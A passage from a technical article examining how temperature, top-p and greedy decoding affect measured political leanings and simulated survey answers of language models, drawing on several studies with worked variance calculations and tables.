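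Repeating the experiment at the same temperature changed the results about as much as switching to greedy decoding did. The single run and the four-run average differ by up to 0.023, so most of the changes under greedy decoding could be chance. This is much better evidence than a non-significant test because it measures the change and compares it with the size of the effect under study. The partisan introduction clearly mattered more than the decoding rule.

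However, the table shows only how much a model's position differs between prompts. If greedy decoding moved the model's answers to the left by the same amount under every introduction, those differences would stay the same. The check therefore supports the finding that models adapt to the asker, but it doesn't show that decoding has as little effect on their left-leaning answers to the plain prompt.

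The GPT-5 result may not come from greedy decoding, because that model appears to accept only the default temperature. Törnberg and Schimmel accessed all six models through an intermediary service, which may have dropped the unsupported setting without reporting an error. If so, the last column shows one more randomly sampled run for GPT-5.

Most of the individual answers were stable too. In more than half of the combinations of model, question and introduction, all four answers at temperature 1 were the same distance from the Democrats' answers, usually because the model chose the same letter each time. Answers varied most when the asker claimed to be a Republican. The researchers suggest this introduction pushed the models towards the boundary between two neighbouring options.

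### Simulated voters at three temperatures

In a study of simulated Chilean voters, the summary result stayed stable even though many individual answers changed. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data from a website on which people had repeatedly chosen between two policy proposals. They gave nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families the age, sex and political self-placement of each of 1,991 adults, and had the models choose between the same 20 pairs of proposals that each person had seen. Each model answered once per pair at each of three temperatures (0, 0.2 and 0.7), with top-p set to 1, which truncates nothing.

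Temperature hardly affected the main measure, which was how often the model chose the same proposal as the person. For each model, the highest and lowest of the three results differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and for each of the three Gemma models, they differed by only 0.1 points.

Other results in the same study changed much more. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional map that places simulated voters who make similar choices close together. They then measured the distance between the average left-wing and the average right-wing voter, as a percentage of the same distance for real voters. The table also shows how often each model chose its more common letter, A or B. That figure is calculated from two published numbers, by taking the map's accuracy at predicting choices and subtracting the amount by which it beats always guessing the more common letter. It covers each person's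 last two choices, 3,982 in all.

| Model | Temperature | Same choice as the person | More common letter | Left–right distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 54.6% | 60.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.7 | 53.4% | 80.9% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 52.3% | 54.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 38% |
| Ministral 3, 3B | 0 | 51.0% | 77.7% | 20% |
| Ministral 3, 3B | 0.7 | 51.0% | 62.4% | 13% |
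| Gemma 4, 31B | 0 | 56.7% | 54.0% | 16% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.7 | 56.7% | 53.7% | 16% |

Qwen3-14B chose its more common letter about 20 percentage points more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. Since the pairs of proposals were identical, the model must have changed at least a fifth of its answers, but its agreement with the real voters fell by only 1.2 points. For Qwen3-32B, at least 17% of the answers changed, while agreement fell by 0.2 points.

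Agreement between the models and real voters stayed the same because it was close to chance from the start. The models matched people's choices 51% to 57% of the time, and random guessing would match them 50% of the time. Voters also chose A and B about equally often. When a model's answer has almost no connection with the person's choice, switching it to the other answer creates about as many matches as it removes. Agreement would therefore stay near 50% even if a new decoding rule changed half the answers.

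Sampling made Qwen's answers more one-sided, even though a higher temperature usually makes answers more varied. Near-ties could explain this. Suppose a model gives letter A a probability of 49% on four pairs out of ten and nearly 100% on the other six. Greedy decoding chooses A in 60% of cases, because it picks B in every near-tie. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 also chooses A in nearly half the near-ties, which raises the total to about 79%. The probabilities are invented, but the totals are close to the figures for Qwen3-14B, although other causes are possible.

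The changes in left–right distance are harder to interpret. The map depends on a random starting point, and these figures use only one, so the fitting procedure may account for some of the change. Even so, a researcher using only temperature zero would have reported that Qwen3-32B reproduces well over half of the left–right distance, while one using 0.7 would have reported little more than a third.

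### Why totals are steadier than single answers

*Hi Gemini* is the clearest example of individual answers changing between runs while the totals stay stable. In its second run, the answer named a different party for 15% of the 6,022 voters, but the parties' overall shares barely changed. This stability is expected if the answers vary independently, because individual changes mostly cancel out across so many voters.

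Suppose that a voter has a probability $q$ of getting a particular party in each run. The chance of getting it in exactly one of two runs is $2q(1-q)$. This is also the variance of the change in that voter's contribution to the party's total, and for independent answers the variances add up. If a share $d$ of $N$ answers changes from one run to the next, the standard deviation of the change in any party's share is therefore at most

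$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

With $d=0.15$ and $N=6{,}022$, that is 0.5 percentage points. At the same rate of change, it is 4.9 points for a questionnaire of 62 agree-or-disagree statements. The voting study's totals were therefore about ten times as stable as a single questionnaire's would be, even though individual answers were equally likely to change.

The voters' answers may not have been fully independent, because *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* submitted them to the model, Gemini 3 Flash, in files of 20. If all the answers in a file changed together, the standard deviation would rise to about 2.2 points. That is still small compared with the study's main finding, which is that Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right German party, to 29% of the voters, while a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to about 19%. The second run rules out chance as the explanation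 for that gap.

The repeated runs don't rule out an effect of decoding. The paper gives no temperature or top-p value and describes no change of settings between runs. Repeating a study this way shows how much results vary under one setting, but not whether another setting would have produced different results.

The more answers a researcher averages, the less random variation affects the result, because chance moves some answers one way and some the other. A new decoding rule can move many answers in the same direction, so averaging may not remove its effect. In the earlier four-option example, top-p at 0.6 reduced agreement from 55% to 46%. If every statement on a questionnaire had those probabilities, average agreement would fall by 9 percentage points, whether there were 62 statements or 6,000.

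Decoding effects can also cancel out. In the reconstruction of the Political Compass by Debevc and colleagues, moving an economic answer one step along the four-option scale changes the score by about 0.37 points on average. If a new temperature moved three of the 18 economic answers one step to the right and three one step to the left, a third of the economic answers would change but the score would stay the same. Six one-step changes in random directions would typically move the score by about 0.9 points on the 20-point scale.

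A stable total is enough to judge whether a model leans left overall, but it is little help in predicting what the model will tell one user about one policy. For that, a researcher has to compare the answers to each statement under both settings, with enough samples to distinguish a change in the probabilities from chance.

### What auditors of commercial models can change

These checks are becoming harder to run on the most widely used models because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the sampling settings on recent ones (see the first section). Researchers can repeat a question to see what users get at the provider's settings, but they can't tell from the answers whether those settings have removed a minority answer.

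An auditor can change temperature and top-p on GPT-5.2 only with reasoning turned off. The final answer depends on the reasoning, so results from this comparison may not apply to the version that most people use.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia chose models with downloadable weights so that they could fix the exact version and decoding settings, and others could repeat the runs. Because of this choice, their results may not carry over to commercial systems.

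Auditors who set a temperature should also check that it takes effect, especially when they use an intermediary service. They can find a statement on which the model gives mixed answers at the default setting, then present it 20 more times at temperature zero. If the model splits 70 to 30 at the default, the chance of 20 identical answers from ordinary sampling is less than one in a thousand, so identical answers indicate that the setting works. Another 70 to 30 split suggests that the service ignored it.

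### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

A few of those 20 answers may differ even when the setting takes effect. Greedy decoding itself involves no randomness, but the same prompt can give slightly different probabilities each time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, trace most of this variation to rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors are far more precise, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and graphics chips do many of them in parallel.

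Providers process requests from many users together in batches to save time, and the software may split up the calculation differently for batches of different sizes, which can change the order of the additions. A researcher who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different scores because the server was busier the second time. Joshi and colleagues credit the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a main reason commercial models seem unpredictable at temperature zero.

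Such tiny differences usually have no effect because the most likely token stays the most likely, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 50.0% and "disagree" 49.9%, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then returns the opposite stance. In a long answer, everything after the changed token can change as well. There are many more near-ties when a model reasons at length before choosing an option than when it answers with a single letter.

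Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and others in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature zero. They also report that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question, tend to be more stable than the exact wording. Stance is closer to a final answer than to exact wording, so the results of a political questionnaire with one-letter answers should vary less between runs than a comparison of full texts.

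Software can prevent this variation by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the model. It also can't prevent differences caused by a provider replacing a model without changing its name or moving it to other hardware. OpenAI has offered a seed setting and an identifier for the system's current configuration to help developers notice such changes, but promised only that results would be "mostly" consistent.

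Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output is the wrong goal. They distinguish it from what they call distributional reproducibility, where the share of each answer stays the same even though single answers vary. This is usually the more useful standard for a study of political stance. If an auditor reports that a model agreed with a statement in 60% of 400 draws, others can check that figure on different hardware, while a single greedy answer to a nearly tied question may change on a second attempt.

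Repeated answers at temperature zero can't replace those 400 draws, because how often they differ depends on rounding and server load, not on the model's probabilities. The model might answer "agree" nine times out of ten to a statement with a split of 50.0 to 49.9 if rounding usually favours that answer.

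## How greedy decoding moves uncertainty from the answers to the prompts

Rewording a prompt can tip a near-tie between answers, as rounding can, but it usually changes the model's probabilities far more than rounding does. Greedy decoding can then turn a modest change in probability into the opposite answer. Debevc and colleagues measured this on the Political Compass and concluded that greedy decoding can make a model look more stable than it is. The variation shows up between prompts instead of between repeated answers to the same prompt.

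### One statement in two wordings

Suppose a model agrees with a statement 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another, and a researcher uses both wordings equally often. "Agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0.

With sampling, the answers to each wording have a variance of $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The two averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between wordings is $0.1^2=0.01$. With greedy decoding, the answer is always "agree" under the first wording and always "disagree" under the second, so the variance within each wording is 0 and the variance between them is $0.5^2=0.25$. The total variance is 0.25 with either method.

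The calculation uses the law of total variance. If $C$ is the score and $s$ the version of the prompt, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[C]=\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\operatorname{Var}[C\mid s]\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}_s\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]\bigr).$$

The first term is the average variance of the answers when the prompt stays the same, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy. The second is the variance of the average answer across prompts, which they call prompt sensitivity. Lowering the temperature moves variance gradually from the first term to the second:

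| Temperature | Agreement, first wording | Agreement, second wording | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.247 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.213 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.103 | 0.147 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.250 |

The total stays at exactly 0.25 only because the two wordings' agreement rates are equally far above and below 50%. For a yes-or-no answer, the total variance is $Q(1-Q)$, where $Q$ is the overall share of agreement, so it changes whenever greedy decoding moves that share closer to or further from 50%. If the wordings produced 60% and 55% agreement, the total would be 0.244 under sampling but zero under greedy decoding, because the model would agree every time. Adding more wordings that produce majority agreement would never reveal the uncertainty in its answers. If the wordings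 produced 51% and 10% agreement, greedy decoding would raise the total from 0.212 to 0.25. Only an experiment can show whether the two terms offset each other in real models.

### Eight models and 300 prompts per condition

Debevc and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion, each at three levels of numerical precision. They gave the model no role in one condition and, in the other five, prompted it to answer as a centrist or as a supporter of one of the four corners of the political compass, such as the authoritarian left.

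For every combination of model, precision and condition, the researchers drew 300 prompt configurations. These varied the language, the instructions, the introductory text, the answer labels, the order of the options and the description of the role. The conditions with a role have 134,400 possible configurations. The researchers chose the 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, so that each setting of each factor appears about equally often. Each of the 14 languages, for example, appears in about 21 of them.

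They then read the answer probabilities directly, applying the softmax function to the scores of the four answer labels alone. Their reconstructed scoring function is a weighted sum. If option $k$ of statement $q$ is worth $w_{qk}$ points and has probability $p_{qk}$, the expected score is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]=\sum_q\sum_k w_{qk}\,p_{qk}.$$

The direct readings also took less computing time, about 40 GPU hours in total, compared with about 672 for a smaller English-only test with written answers.

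A model that always picked the first option listed would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks distinctly authoritarian. To cancel this bias out of the average, the researchers used four arrangements of the labels and options, each in about 75 of the 300 configurations. The effect of option order still counts towards prompt sensitivity, as does the effect of language, which often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale.

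### Temperatures from 0 to 2

The temperature sweep covered only the four largest models, because the smaller ones scored close to the origin at every temperature. Total volatility, which combines response entropy and prompt sensitivity, stayed about the same across temperatures for these four models. As the temperature fell, response entropy fell and prompt sensitivity rose, as in the two-wording example. An auditor who runs one prompt at temperature zero will therefore see no variation, even if total volatility is as large as at temperature 1.

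The curves were nearly flat for the Gemma family but steep for Qwen, with a large shift from response entropy to prompt sensitivity as the temperature fell. Near-certain answers would produce Gemma's pattern. If two wordings gave 99% and 1% agreement, the variance within wordings would be only about 0.01 at temperature 1, leaving greedy decoding almost no variance to move. Debevc and colleagues suggest that post-training made Gemma overconfident, but they tested only post-trained models, so they can't confirm this.

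Greedy decoding raised Qwen's prompt sensitivity on the social axis above its sensitivity on the economic axis. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the usual order at temperature 1. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the economic axis as the less prompt-sensitive one, which would mean the order had not reversed.

### Which temperature separates the personas best

Debevc and colleagues also measured how far apart the assigned political roles were, using the standard deviation of the roles' average scores. They call this the ideological signal. It is near zero when a model scores about the same in its left-wing and right-wing roles.

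They report that the signal fell steadily as the temperature rose, for all four models and on both axes. The same decline appears with two roles that agree with a statement 90% and 10% of the time at temperature 1. The gap between them is 100 points under greedy decoding, 80 at temperature 1 and 50 at temperature 2. Yet the researchers also recommend temperature 1 because it "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal". A signal that falls steadily from temperature 0 to 2 is largest at 0, so the two statements can't both be true of the same quantity.

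A better criterion weighs the signal against the noise. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) defines the best temperature as the one that maximises the reliability ratio,

$$R=\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}}.$$

If total volatility is the noise and stays flat while the signal falls, temperature zero is also best by this criterion. But direct reading removes the randomness of individual draws from the estimated score, leaving only prompt sensitivity as noise. Both prompt sensitivity and the signal fall as the temperature rises, so the best setting depends on which falls faster. It could be temperature 1, although Debevc and colleagues do not make the calculation.

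Greedy decoding can also erase differences between roles. If a model agrees 90% of the time in one role and 60% in another, it agrees every time in both at temperature zero, and the 30-point gap disappears. The simplest argument for temperature 1 is still that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Limits of reading probabilities directly

Direct reading measures the probability of an answer label, but a model may respond differently when it replies freely. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely first letter with the model's generated reply on 414 Pew questions about public issues. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest, partly because the models often refused to answer in their generated replies. Restricting the softmax to four labels hides such refusals.

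Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, raise a further objection. They compared eight ways of extracting answers from ten open models, using political surveys from the US and Germany and 32 million simulated responses. To test robustness, they presented the options as full text or as letters, in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement between the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. The method most like that of Debevc and colleagues scored 0.53 for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters and 0.15 for those with 7 or 8 billion. Letting the model generate an answer, with software restricting it to the valid options, scored 0.74 for the larger models and 0.49 for the smaller ones.

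Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities. They wanted to predict how particular people would answer, so a poor match with those people doesn't show that the probabilities misrepresent the model's own stance. The probabilities' low robustness is a more general problem, and a reason to average over formats as Debevc and colleagues did. Neither greedy decoding nor the default temperature consistently produced simulated answers that better matched those of individual people.

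Many commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens, which can leave out some of the answer options. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the probability outside those 20 tokens equally among the missing options, gives none of them more than the least likely option that did appear, and then rescales the probabilities.

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 6%, the other returned tokens together have 5%, and D is missing. The procedure gives the remaining 4% to D, which rises to 4.2% after rescaling. But D can't be more likely than the twentieth token on the list. If that token has 0.1%, the procedure overstates D's probability at least fortyfold.

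### The case for the modal answer

Unlike the expected score, the modal answer stays the same at every temperature. It also barely depends on how confident a model generally is, which makes models easier to compare.

Debevc and colleagues used modal answers to check whether a model's choices on individual statements consistently pointed in one direction. They calculated how often the modal answer was one of the two "strongly" options and how often it moved the score in a chosen direction, which was the libertarian left for models without a role. Random answers would average 0.5 on both measures, and the measures changed by at most 0.05 across the three levels of numerical precision.

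Without a role, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model chose a "strongly" option on 79% of economic statements, but only half its answers pointed left. It scored near the centre because its strong answers cancelled out. For the 27-billion-parameter model, 71% of economic answers pointed left. When the prompt told that model to be centrist, it mostly expressed the same leanings more mildly. Its share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while its share of left-pointing answers fell only to 64%.

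Greedy decoding is also more reproducible, except when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and in batches of 32. At one common 16-bit precision, the most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, about 0.2%. At each of these positions, the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, which is a split closer than about 51 to 49 if there are only two options. At 32-bit precision, no token changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also recommends 32-bit precision for greedy decoding, after finding that lower precision made a reasoning model's accuracy vary widely between hardware setups.

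A reproducible modal answer may still change when the prompt is reworded. Debevc and colleagues averaged their modal results over 900 configurations, so the averages didn't depend on any one prompt.

### More wordings or more draws

A researcher with a fixed budget has to decide how many wordings to use and how many draws to take of each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between wordings and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within them. With $m$ randomly chosen wordings and $n$ independent draws of each, the variance of the overall mean is

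$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

In *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025), the researchers derive the same formula for benchmark scores, with test questions in place of wordings. More draws reduce only the second term. If the budget is $B=mn$ calls, the formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{B}.$$

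The second term now depends only on the budget, while the first shrinks with every added wording. If new wordings take no effort to prepare, the best plan is to use each one once.

Suppose half of a large pool of wordings produce 60% agreement and the other half 40%. The table shows the standard error of the average agreement after 300 calls.

| Wordings | Draws per wording | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
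|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 10.4 points | 50 points |
| 10 | 30 | 4.2 points | 15.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

With 300 wordings, the two decoding rules are equally precise because the total variance is the same. With fewer wordings, greedy decoding is much less precise because repeating a prompt adds no information. Direct reading removes the second term of the formula, so reading each of 30 wordings once gives a standard error of 1.8 points, lower than any of the 300-call plans.

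In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested different ways of dividing a budget on a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Asking every question three times under one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan, based on a small pilot study, that added questions first and then prompts. The Political Compass has a fixed set of 62 statements, so a researcher can go straight to adding prompts.

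New wordings do take work, however, because someone has to write and check them. If preparing one costs as much as $c$ calls, the best number of draws per wording is approximately

$$n^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the example the variance ratio is 24, so if preparing each wording takes the equivalent of ten calls, the best choice is about 15 draws per wording. The best number depends heavily on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports results for 12 models, ten prompts and 100 samples of each. Prompts explained only 4.22% of the variance in how many ideas the models produced, compared with 33.70% for repeated sampling. For originality, prompts explained 36.43% and repeated sampling 10.56%. If preparing each prompt again takes the equivalent of ten calls, the formula gives about nine draws per prompt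 for the number of ideas and about two for originality.

A few repeated draws are also necessary to separate the two kinds of variance. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests models on reworded questions with only one run per version, and its estimate of the effect of prompts is therefore an upper limit. Even 30 draws leave a noticeable error. In the two-wording example, chance adds $0.24/30=0.008$ to the variance of the observed shares, nearly doubling the true figure of 0.01. If $\hat q_i$ is the observed share for wording $i$ and $s^2$ the variance of those shares, a corrected estimate is

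$$\hat\sigma_b^2=s^2-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\hat q_i(1-\hat q_i)}{n-1}.$$

All of this assumes the researcher wants an average over many possible wordings. Someone studying one exact prompt, such as the one built into a voting-advice product, should sample every response from that prompt.

### What carries over to top-p

Debevc and colleagues did not test top-p in their temperature sweep. Their direct readings do not use top-p, and their separate test with written answers used it only at fixed values. Messing notes that researchers could treat top-p, like temperature, as a factor in a variance analysis.

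The law of total variance and the formula for dividing a budget hold under any decoding rule. The modal answer stays the same at every $p$. When $p$ is small enough to leave only one option, top-p sampling moves the same variance from the answers to the prompts as greedy decoding does.

The gradual trade-off and constant total variance do not carry over to top-p. In the original two-wording example, any $p$ above 0.6 keeps both options, so the variance within wordings stays at 0.24 and the variance between them at 0.01. At 0.6 or below, only the leading option remains under each wording, and these variances change to 0 and 0.25. When the wordings are less symmetrical, top-p can change the answers to only one of them. If they produce 70% and 40% agreement, a top-p of 0.65 raises the first to 100% and leaves the second at 40%. Average agreement rises from 55% to 70%, and total variance falls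 from 0.248 to 0.21.

Mild truncation has less effect on one-token answers. The 5-point limit for top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1 applies to each prompt's share of agreement, so the standard deviation of those shares across prompts can't change by more than 5 points. Researchers who have read the probabilities can calculate the exact effect for any $p$ without running the model again. They need the values from before rescaling to the four options, because top-p applies its threshold to the whole vocabulary.

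## Models that give the same answer almost every time

The decoding rule has little effect when a model puts almost all of its probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often does this on opinion questions, even at temperature 1 with no truncation.

In silicon sampling, researchers use a model in place of survey respondents. They describe a person, called a persona, in the prompt and ask for that person's answer. They collect one answer for each of many personas and treat the results as a poll.

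People who fit the same short description often disagree, so a model's answers for one persona should vary too. Suppose 60% of the people who fit each persona agree with a statement. A model that sampled answers in that proportion would produce a poll with about 60% agreement, while one that always gave the most likely answer would produce 100%.

### Fifty calls for each simulated respondent

Jang and colleagues took 20 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales and paired each with five personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran each of the 100 pairs through GPT-4o 50 times. All 50 answers were identical for 57 pairs. The most common answer made up more than 95% of answers for 75 pairs and more than 90% for 80 pairs.

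They conclude that the draw silicon sampling relies on "does not exist". That is too strong for these data. After 50 identical answers, another answer could still have a probability of up to about 6%, and the other 43 pairs did vary. Jang and colleagues measured the variation with Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers that chose option $k$. It is 0 when all the answers match and 1.61 when five options are equally common. The average over all 100 pairs was 0.145. Since 57 pairs contributed nothing, the other 43 averaged about 0.34, which is the entropy of a 90 to 10 split between two options.

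By these figures, top-p sampling at 0.95 would have given the same answers as greedy decoding for about three quarters of the pairs. This fraction is approximate because the shares were estimated from 50 draws.

### How large the gaps between options can be

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on tasks with a known correct distribution. They told it to output A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it chose B every time. They also told it to give 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, but it always answered 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%.

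These tasks test whether a model can randomise on request, which is different from having a mixed opinion. A person who could give only one answer to the first task might also reasonably choose A.

For some of the tasks, the researchers also read the scores of the two most likely answers. The difference between the scores, $g$, is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If only those two answers are possible, the share of the leading one at temperature $t$ is

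$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/t}}.$$

The table applies this formula to four of the measured gaps. The last column gives the temperature, $g/\ln(0.7/0.3)$, that would produce a 70 to 30 split.

| Task | Gap in nats | Leading answer, t = 1 | Leading answer, t = 2 | Temperature for 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, 50–30–20 | 3.75 | 97.7% | 86.7% | 4.4 |
| A or B, no probabilities given | 6.50 | 99.8% | 96.3% | 7.7 |
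| 1 or 5, equally often | 9.21 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 10.9 |
| A or B, 70–30 | 14.75 | over 99.9999% | 99.94% | 17.4 |

Asking for a 70 to 30 split more than doubled the gap between A and B, making the model more likely to give the same answer each time.

With two options at temperature 1, the leading answer's share reaches $p$, which makes top-p sampling identical to greedy decoding, when

$$g\ge\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

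which is 2.94 nats for $p=0.95$ and 4.60 for $p=0.99$. A gap of 3.75 nats gives the leading answer 97.7%, so top-p at 0.95 removes the other one. Top-p at 0.99 keeps both.

Raising the temperature can't offset the largest gaps either. Even a gap of 14 nats would need a temperature of 16.5 to produce a 70 to 30 split, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. A temperature near 17 would also make the text incoherent. A token 30 nats below the leader normally has almost no chance of being chosen, but at that temperature it would be about a sixth as likely as the leader, and a vocabulary contains many such tokens.

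However, none of the gaps in the table comes from an opinion question. A 90 to 10 split, typical of the 43 pairs with some variation, is a gap of only 2.2 nats, and raising the temperature to 2 would turn it into 75 to 25. Temperature can therefore change the answers to questions where the model's answers already vary, but it has little effect on the rest.

### Temperature and top-p on opinion questions

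Jang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that varied $p$ itself on opinion questions. They used 13 OpinionQA questions and 100 personas, with one answer from GPT-4o per persona and question. They then pooled the answers to each question and compared them with the answers of real respondents in Pew's surveys. Their measure was total variation distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

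$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k|P_k-Q_k|.$$

It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

| Temperature | p | Distance from Pew respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.479 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.471 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.463 |
| 1 | 1 (separate run) | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.493 |
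| 1 | 0.5 | 0.490 |

Two rows with identical settings differ by 0.010. Each of the three truncated runs is within 0.007 of the untruncated run in its own series, so the experiment showed no effect of top-p beyond the variation between repeated runs. Raising the temperature steadily lowered the distance, but only by 0.027 across the whole range.

The result for $p=0.5$ is the most informative because that setting could move half the probability of a one-token answer, and it works like greedy decoding wherever one option has a majority. GPT-4o's pooled answers to these questions would therefore probably have looked much the same under greedy decoding.

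The experiment covered one model and few questions, and pooling can hide changes that cancel out between personas.

Ahnert and colleagues varied temperature and top-k, but not $p$, for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The match between simulated and human answers within demographic groups was mostly stable, except that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 improved under some settings when they had to pick a single option.

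Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the decoding. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt between calls. This lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 on the full set of 100 questions, and raised the average entropy from 0.145 to 0.562 on the 20 questions with repeated calls. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening words barely helped.

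A persona that gives the same answer 50 times under one prompt may answer differently when the options are reordered. GPT-4o's answers vary little when the same prompt is repeated, but a good deal between prompts.

### Before and after post-training

Debevc and colleagues suspected that post-training had made Gemma overconfident, but could not confirm it. Jang and colleagues tested the idea by comparing three base models, which have only been through pretraining, with their post-trained versions, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks with known distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five options. The table gives the average distance from the correct distribution at temperature 1 with no truncation.

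| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 0.3, 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The post-trained version did worse on average in every family, although the base models were also poor at the five-option tasks. But the post-trained Llama model did better than its base model on the 70 to 30 task, where it was off by 0.02 and the base model by 0.15.

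OLMo 2's developers released the model after every stage of training, so the researchers could track how the distance changed during post-training. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each stage built on the one before, so these numbers don't measure what any stage would have done alone.

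Other kinds of additional training didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on a huge amount of text without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model.

The main comparison has a weakness. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed them three worked examples and gave the post-trained models none. To rule out the prompt as the cause, they blended the two versions of a model while keeping the prompt fixed. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the weights before and after post-training, the blend is

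$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.198 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.459 at $\alpha=1$. Exaggerating the change with $\alpha=1.25$ raised it to 0.519. The average probability of the top answer rose from 59% to 85% and then 95%. This is good evidence that the change in weights concentrates probability on the top answer, though the difference in prompts seems to have inflated the original Qwen result of 0.54.

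Jang and colleagues suggest that some models give the same answer almost every time because training usually rewards answers one at a time. If "agree" earns an average reward of 0.6 and "disagree" earns 0.5, a model that agrees with probability $q$ earns an average of $0.5+0.1q$, which is highest when it always agrees. A small difference in reward can therefore produce near-certainty, unless training also penalises moving away from the model's original probabilities. The researchers did not test this explanation.

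All of this evidence on post-training comes from artificial tasks. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on real opinion questions, 59 Pew items about economics. The models answered each question 100 times in their own words, and another model assigned each reply to one of Pew's four options. Each model also estimated the percentage of respondents who would choose each option. The table shows the average distance from the human answers, across prompts for the general public and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants.

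| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
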